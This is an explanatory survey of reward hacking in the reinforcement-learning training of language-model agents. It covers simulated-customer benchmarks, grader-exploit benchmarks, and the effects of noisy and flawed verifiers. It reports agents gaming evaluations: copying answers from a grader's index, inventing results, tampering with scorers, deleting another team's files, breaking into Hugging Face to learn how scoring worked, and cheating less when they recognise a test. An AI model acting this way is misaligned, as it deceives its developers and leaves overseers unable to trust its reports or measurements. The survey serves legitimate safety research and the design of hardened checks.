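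In one example, employees book business trips, and a flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval before the agent can issue the ticket. The database enforces such rules by rejecting forbidden changes and returning an error. But the agent can also write to the approvals table, so this rule is only as strong as the restrictions on who may record an approval.

The conversation ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal, when the agent has strayed too far to recover, or after 50 turns. A program then counts the rows that differ from the required final state, ignoring timestamps and automatically assigned identifiers. The agent succeeds only if no rows differ.

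Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and book a particular hotel. The cancellation counts as two differences, because the old version of the row must be removed and a new one added. The hotel booking counts as one. Progress is 1 minus the fraction of these three differences that remain.

| Agent's action | Differences remaining | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | 0 |
| Cancels the flight | 1 | 0.67 |
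| Books the wrong hotel | 2 | 0.33 |
| Changes the booking to the right hotel | 0 | 1.00 |

If the agent instead cancelled the wrong booking and made a new one, it would fail, even though the customer would have the right hotel. The tools can't delete rows, so the cancelled booking would remain as a difference.

Zeng and colleagues use the intermediate scores only as penalties. When an action reduces progress or breaks a rule, they lower that turn's advantage during training, even if the conversation as a whole succeeds.

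Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of retail, airline and telecom requests. The model solved 40.7% of the tasks before training, 62.7% after fine-tuning on about 3,000 successful conversations, and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. With fine-tuning on 20,000 conversations and no reinforcement learning, it solved 77.5%. The database check contributed to that result too, because the fine-tuning data included only conversations that left the database in the required state.

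### What the agent can get out of a simulated user

An agent can't earn reward through flattery in this setup. If it talked the customer into a different hotel and ended the conversation on good terms, the rows still wouldn't match and the reward would be zero.

A simulated user may reveal information sooner than a real customer would. Suppose its prompt says that the customer wants the cheapest morning flight, but would accept an afternoon flight under $300 if the morning ones are full. A real customer might mention the afternoon option only after hearing that the morning flights are full, but a certain way of asking may lead the simulated user to recite the whole description at once. The agent can then make the right booking without having learned to ask good questions.

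The reward is accurate in such a case, since the database is in the required state, but it is a misleading measure of how the agent would do with other users. Although the check doesn't depend on what the agent says, the agent still influences the conversation that leads to the result, and can learn to make that conversation unrealistically easy.

The comparison also covers only the database, so an agent that promises a refund by tomorrow when the rules say ten days can still earn full reward.

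### LOGIGEN's predictable and varied customers

Zeng and colleagues tested for this problem, which they call user-simulator hacking, by changing the simulated user's temperature. This setting controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At 0.1 the model nearly always picks the most likely words, and at 1.0 its replies vary much more.

They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters against each version, starting without the example conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both runs. They then tested the agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

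| Measure | Trained at temperature 0.1 | Trained at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Performance with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer | No decline | No decline |
| Performance with GPT-4.1 as the customer | Rose, then fell | Stable or improving, and eventually better |

On retail tasks, the first agent's score with GPT-4.1 peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. Neither its training reward nor tests with the simulated customer it had trained with showed any sign of this drop.

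The curves fit two explanations. The agent may have learned phrases that draw extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, as Zeng and colleagues suspect. Or it may simply have overfitted to one customer's wording and become worse at understanding others. Either would hurt a company deploying the agent, but they call for different remedies. Training with more varied wording should fix overfitting. It may not stop the agent from drawing out hints if most language models recite their instructions when asked in the right way, and a test with GPT-4.1 would then miss the problem too.

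Zeng and colleagues regard a higher temperature as only a first step toward more variety. They also suggest using several different models as customers, giving them different personalities, having them interrupt and make mistakes, and setting harder tasks. They haven't tested these ideas. A developer could also withhold part of the description from the simulated user until the point where a customer would mention it, which would leave less for the agent to extract.

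The same caution applies to their own results. The 79.5% comes from tests in which DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, as it had in training, while many of the rival scores come from tests with GPT-4.1. The main training run used a temperature of 1.0, which should have limited the problem, but a score with a customer model not used in training would be better evidence.

### Shortcuts in longer tasks

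The agent in LOGIGEN can't access the required final state, but agents that work with files and a command line often have some of the grading material in their workspace. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models exploit this when an honest solution is also available. The study didn't train any models.

Each six-step task involves processing data to train a small predictive model, searching logs, speeding up code, or reconstructing records from several files. A program outside the agent's workspace recomputes the results to check whether they are correct. A separate rule-based check searches the record of commands and file accesses for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

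In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log file, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, noticed an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never opened the trained model. The agent then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. A hidden check that recomputed the results exposed the invented figures, but o3's identifiers were correct, so only the record of file accesses showed that it had copied them.

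The table shows the share of runs with an exploit for eight of the models. The harder versions took about twice as many tool calls to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
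| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. Wong and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues found that policies learn exploits more readily on hard problems. Thaman's result suggests that finished models also use exploits more when honest work takes longer.

DeepSeek-AI built V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model but trained R1-Zero almost entirely on automatic checks. R1-Zero's high rate suggests that training on outcome checks can itself teach a model a habit of satisfying checks. However, R1-Zero also lacked the training that teaches chatbots to be helpful and harmless, and that training may keep V3's rate low, so Thaman treats the comparison as evidence of an association.

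Each model attempted ten instances of each kind of work, with six steps per instance, so a single exploit would make up more than 1% of the scored runs for that kind. But Thaman gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for all four kinds, so the rates must reflect some weighting or an error. The difference between V3 and R1-Zero is far too large for either to explain.

### Chain length and hardening

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which each task needed the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off.

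Longer chains offer more opportunities to cheat, so some increase is unavoidable. But if an agent had a 1.5% chance of cheating at each step, 3% of two-step chains and 7% of five-step chains would contain an exploit, which is a smooth rise rather than a jump. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that agents can't verify themselves, because the grader tests it on hidden data. This is plausible, but chains of much smaller tasks showed a similar general trend, averaging 2.3% at length five, so length probably matters too.

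Thaman hardened the environment by randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, protecting the files involved in grading and hiding files that the task didn't require. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading process by itself removed 41.5% of exploits, and restricting file access removed 36.9%. If these two measures had worked independently, together they would have removed about 63%, so the other measures must have contributed to the total reduction of 87.7%.

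The 0.8% rate may be too low, since the rules detect only known kinds of exploit. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules hadn't flagged and found no missed exploits, but with a sample of that size, the rules could still be missing exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs.

### Newer agents on Gray Swan's test

Thaman's models date from 2024 and 2025. In December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched that week by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

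*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

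| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is as recent as the leaders but cheated in nearly a fifth of runs, so recency alone doesn't ensure a low cheating rate. The developers' training must account for much of the difference, but we can't tell from the scores which part of the training is responsible.

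Other tests from 2026 are less reassuring, though most of them used earlier models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on offensive cybersecurity tasks, where an agent proves success by submitting a hidden string called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average. Although the flag is an exact outcome check, 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution or reading the flag from the evaluation's files. Without the passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1%.

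Warnings were not enough to stop the cheating. The strictest instructions reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation system. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

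A low rate can also mean that a model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice placed Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When a sentence at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

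### Agents that look for the grader

Outcome checks don't always stay out of reach as agents become more capable. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists several cases. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to extract a grading rubric from testing software. In another evaluation, it sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched the internet for the encoded answers, and it succeeded in two runs.

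The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident in August, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answer keys. InternetUA, by contrast, describes them as looking for the answers.

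This difference matters when designing a check because a stolen key helps with only one set of tasks and the developer can replace it, while knowing how a grader awards points helps with every task it grades, including new ones. However, METR was studying the agents' behaviour during an evaluation, and its finding doesn't establish what in their training led to that behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to satisfy its grader. A good answer usually satisfies both the grader and the user, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal which of them a model is trying to satisfy. To separate the two, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers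 wanted another. Versions from later in training were more likely to follow the grader's preference.

The run included no safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. It was also only one run of one model, and the conflict between grader and user came from beliefs the researchers had planted. A model that favors its grader over the user won't necessarily break into a computer to find out what the grader rewards.

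*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a possible reason for the trend. Its mathematical framework of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a developer divides 10,000 training episodes evenly among several environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in only 10. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases, so adding environments reduces the reward available to narrow tricks but not to this habit.

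This complicates the remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose. Training with many different customers should stop an agent from relying on the quirks of one, but it may also encourage the more general skill of working out what is in any simulated customer's prompt. In EleutherAI's experiments with 26 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS-20B carried exploitation over to new kinds, which is compatible with this possibility.

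Under this prediction, varied training doesn't have to produce reward-seeking. Doing the task honestly also works across environments, and it earns just as much reward when every check is accurate. The two strategies earn different rewards only where a check is wrong or incomplete, so the balance between them depends on how often that happens. This is an inference from the framework's logic, and the framework's claim about variety is also still a prediction.

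### When the safeguard is also a grader

An outcome check that supplies reward is itself a grader. If training teaches a policy to favor the grader over the user, adding such a check changes what the policy optimizes for, but doesn't make it serve the user. This is harmless where the check covers everything that matters, as it nearly does for a problem with a whole-number answer. In customer service, such a policy would leave the database in the right state but tell the customer whatever would end the conversation.

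Audits also become harder. The earlier calculations of how many tasks to audit assume that the policy can't distinguish audited tasks from the rest. A policy that looks for signs of grading would benefit from identifying those tasks, and Fable 5.2's response to one added sentence suggests that current models can act on such signs. A check that the developer uses only for measurement has an advantage, because training never rewards the policy for satisfying it. But its results will still be too favourable if the policy detects the test and behaves better during it.

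None of these studies compares a policy trained on outcome checks with a similar one trained on a judge's verdicts, so they don't show which kind of reward produces more reward-seeking. Access controls are still useful. A policy that optimizes only for its grade has to do the work if it can't find the answers or change the verdict, and Thaman's hardened environments removed most of the known shortcuts without making the tasks harder to solve. But access controls can fail, since OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that reached Hugging Face. Before relying on a check, a developer therefore needs to have capable agents try to find its answers or change its verdict.

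## Which properties of a task limit exploitation

The cases so far range from training with no check on the result to training with a check on every response. The table compares the main ones.

| Case | Signal the policy could influence | Check on the result | Share and weight of the check | Could the policy reach the check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Simulated users' ratings | None | – | – | Harmful replies to gullible users |
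| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Users' thumbs-up ratings, among other signals | None known | – | – | Flattery; OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' reactions | Partial: users run the code | Unpublished | Yes, by not editing | Fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward |
| Online shop | Customer's rating | Simulated purchase, shown before the rating | Every conversation, but only through the rating | It could withhold facts, not change them | True utility of 0.18, against −0.71 without the check |
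| Mathematics, lowest step score | Step scores | Answer key | A tenth of problems, worth 1 point | No | Stable training |
| Mathematics, sum of step scores | Step scores | Answer key | A tenth of problems, worth 1 point | No | Collapse at step 25 |
| Mathematics with a weaker judge | Judge's votes | Answer key | Measurement only | No | Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell |
| Mathematics with a fine-tuned checker | Checker's reading of the answer | Answer key | Every response, whole reward | Not the key, but the reading of it | Collapse after about 450 steps |
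| LeetCode problems | Result of a replaceable test function | The tests in that function | Every response, 3 of 3.5 points | Yes | Hacks in 79% of responses |
| Twelve-digit puzzle | Check of the last two digits | Audit of the whole answer | A quarter of accepted responses, heavily weighted | No | 95.2% correct, against 2.2% without audits |
| Medical advice | Judge's rubric marks | None; a panel of models for comparison | Measurement only | No | More complete answers that the panel rated worse overall |
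| Instruction following | None | Word counts, keywords and the like | Every response, whole reward | No, but it covered only form | More instructions met, worse answers |
| Customer service | Simulated customer's replies | Final state of the database | Every conversation, whole reward | No, but it could draw out hints | More tasks solved; one agent got worse with an unfamiliar customer |

Two rows of the table show runs with an answer key for a tenth of the problems. Only one of these runs collapsed, because extra planning steps in that run earned far more reward than correct answers. The developer's choice of which tasks to check can also matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies earned reward for agreeing with their own most common answer. Adding correct answers for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not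 when they picked problems at random.

Most rows in the table differ in model, task and length of training, so a pattern across them is weak evidence for the effect of any single property. Experiments that changed one property and kept the rest fixed are more informative.

| Property | Has an experiment varied it directly? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The right result is fixed before the attempt | Yes, in mathematics | Strong for short answers |
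| The check covers everything the developer wants | Yes, in logic puzzles and code | Strong that gaps can matter, mixed on when they do |
| The policy can't reach the check | Yes, in code and a simulated world | Strong |
| The policy can't predict which tasks the developer checks | Not in these cases | Inferred |
| Honest attempts often succeed | Yes, but other things changed too | Moderate |
| The policy rarely produces the exploit | Yes, with planted exploits | Strong on which exploit comes first, weaker on whether any does |
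| The outcome arrives soon enough | Only with simulated outcomes | Moderate for seeing the result, inferred for the length of the delay |

### A result fixed before the attempt

Kenton and colleagues trained the same policy on the same problems using either a judge or an answer key, and accuracy fell after its peak only with the judge. But the key was also more accurate than the judge, so the comparison doesn't show that fixing the answer in advance prevented the decline.

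Zhou comes closer by varying only the timing of the judge's own answer. Requiring the judge to write its answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%.

Zhou also estimates how much of the policy's answer leaked into the judge's supposed solution. The 71.9% exceeds the 7% limit for an independent judge by Δ ≈ 0.65, and Zhou proves that the two answers must then share at least 2Δ² ≈ 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of information, slightly more than the answer to a yes-or-no question provides. The attempt can't influence an answer key written beforehand. All of this evidence comes from problems with short answers, and an essay has no fixed result to compare.

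### A check that covers everything the developer wants

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a policy read descriptions of trains and had to state the rule that separated eastbound from westbound ones, such as that trains with a red car go east. A narrow check tested only whether the response classified the listed trains correctly, so a policy could pass by listing each train and its direction. A stricter check renamed all the trains and cars before testing the response, so a list of the old names failed while a real rule still worked.

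Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, changing only the check that supplied the reward. When a narrow check supplied it, a gap between the rewards and the results of a stricter check opened midway through training and kept growing, but the gap stayed near zero when the model was trained on the stricter check.

Gaps in test coverage did much less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained a small Qwen model on 250 simple Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two resulting models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with an upper limit of 0.75. About 48% of the passes that the larger set rejected came from definitely wrong programs, so the original tests had rewarded real bugs. These passes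 did not become more common during training, and two other model families gave broadly similar results.

The difference probably comes from how many tasks each exploit works on. Listing the trains passes on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same habit. A bug that gets past one task's three tests usually doesn't help on the next task. In the largest category of bugs that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. EleutherAI's experiments with 26 kinds of exploit fit this explanation, but it is still an inference, because the studies also used different models and tasks.

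A developer can find many gaps of this kind before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the false passes.

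### A check the policy cannot reach or predict

Some of the clearest evidence concerns whether an agent can access the reward or the tests. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated world, moving the reward out of the agent's reach cut tampering from 78% of episodes to about the rate expected by accident. Wong and colleagues' models hardly ever hacked when they couldn't replace the tests.

An early period without hacking doesn't show that the check is secure. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite the program evaluating them. The policies' first attempts failed and they went back to honest work, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest work brought little reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of responses and solving 1.2% of the problems.

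None of the cases in the table varied whether the policy could predict which tasks the developer would check. The closest evidence is that chatbots learned to treat gullible users differently from others. A policy might also learn to treat checked tasks differently, but this is an inference, since the cues that identify a checked task are different from those that identify a gullible user.

### Honest attempts that often succeed

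Lyu et al. and Wong et al. both saw less exploitation on easier problems, although the easy and hard problems also differed in other ways. Zhou changed the policy's success rate mainly by allowing or suppressing its reasoning. When allowed to reason, the policy was given harder variants of the problems but still solved 76% to 88% of them before self-play. After self-play, the judge overrated it by 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 when its reasoning was suppressed.

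Zhou's limit on the gap, which shrinks as accuracy rises, can explain this result. GRPO's large advantages for rare successes are not a possible explanation, because Zhou used DPO. The relevant measure is how often this policy succeeds rather than how hard the benchmark is supposed to be. On the two hardest levels of MATH, Qwen3-4B solved 64% of the problems with reasoning, and its judge overrated it by only 9 points before any self-play.

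### An exploit the policy rarely produces

Lyu and colleagues planted strings and found that a policy first exploits the string that earns the most rewards at the start. Their evidence that planting more of a string makes exploitation more likely is weaker, because the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Frequency is only half of the explanation in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained policies to add decimal numbers, using a check that accepted any response containing a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy solved 85.6% of problems when trained with an accurate check, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then do the arithmetic, while with "python" it learned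 to write imitation computer code and make up the output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain t

The true advantage is the one an accurate check would have given. C(t) is negative when responses with the pattern are usually worse than the rest of their group. If the pattern is common, a negative C(t) makes accuracy collapse, while a positive C(t) lets accuracy rise but level off too early, because nearly every response already earns full reward. Rare patterns with a negative C(t) tend to disappear, but those with a positive C(t) can spread along with good work, so rarity protects mainly against the more harmful exploits.

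For this comparison, Egashira and colleagues used three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses, with one training run per phrase. Even the rarest phrases were fairly common, so the experiment provides little evidence about an exploit that the policy produces once in 10,000 responses.

### An outcome that arrives soon enough

In the shop example, Liang and colleagues compared ratings given before and after the customer saw the result, and found direct evidence that seeing it helps. But the simulation produced the result immediately, and none of the cases in the table varied the delay before a real outcome.

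A long delay causes problems even when the eventual outcome is accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a line of code typically went 40 days before programmers changed it. Cursor could release about 190 new versions of Composer in that time. A penalty for the original edit would come too late to keep that edit from influencing those versions, and by then the policy might no longer write such edits. This conclusion is inferred from the release schedule rather than from an experiment.

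### How much random error a check can contain

Even a check with all these properties makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, choosing them at random. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the direction of learning then depends on a single number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Here J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In a large group where a quarter of the answers are right, the check accepts 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 37.5% of responses, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.48. Right answers get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ +1.08, and wrong ones get −0.36. A perfect check would give +1.73 and −0.58, so the noisy check's average advantages have the same signs but are about 63% as large. If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average advantage. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

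*Rate or Fate?* tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems with artificial errors in the reward. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
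| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At the same J of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which helps explain the difference. When few answers are right and the check rejects most of them, it accepts very few answers overall, so the spread is small and each accepted answer gets a large advantage.

In theory, if J is positive, random errors only slow learning down, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. With a KL penalty, the errors also make training settle at a lower accuracy, because they weaken the effect of the reward but not the pull towards the reference model.

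How the errors fall within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Python tasks and swapped passes and failures throughout some groups of test results, which reverses those groups' advantages. Swapping them in a share p of groups makes the average update (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 60% of it when p = 0.2. At that rate, the policy's average test score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with correct rewards, although the margin of error allows for a loss of 2.9 points. At 30% the score fell by about 2 points, and at 40% it fell much further.

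Inverting rewards for individual responses did more harm than inverting them for whole groups. The best score was 0.864 with 10% of responses inverted individually, compared with 0.891 with 10% of groups inverted. One likely reason is that individual errors at this rate put at least one wrong reward in 57% of groups of eight, while inverting whole groups affects only 10% of them.

Real checks may not make such tidy errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may account for some of it. They also cite one study in which training made the policy worse when judges were at most 81% accurate and improved it when they were at least 92% accurate. These figures are not general thresholds.

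Qwen models may also make training look more tolerant of errors than it is. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4.

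Some policies that seemed to learn from entirely wrong answer keys had in fact received some right answers, according to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026). A checker had mistakenly rejected these answers, so the researchers had used them as wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in one study were right. When the wrong answers really were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points if they made up 10% of the key and by 9.8 points if they made up all of it.

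### Why policies learn systematic errors

A policy can learn to trigger a check's systematic errors but not its random ones, and J changes during training as it does so. For example, a check that accepts any response containing "python" makes few errors while the policy rarely writes the word. Once every response contains it, the check accepts all wrong answers and J is zero. A low error rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence that the check will stay accurate.

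A check's error rate can be misleading. Egashira and colleagues compared a check that accepted any answer close enough to the right one with a check that accepted close answers only on one side of it, for example only if they were too high. The one-sided check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse policies, probably because it trained them to miss consistently in one direction.

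Systematic rejections usually do less damage because the policy can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo policy repeated English words in a way that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. After a delay, both policies improved at arithmetic. But if a check rejects every answer in some subject, changing the language or format doesn't help, and the policy learns nothing in that subject.

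When Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed check and a perfect one during training, the exploit usually persisted because the policy learned to include the rewarded word and also solve the problem. The flawed check then accepted every answer, so the steps that used it provided no training signal, and all further improvement came from the steps with the perfect check.
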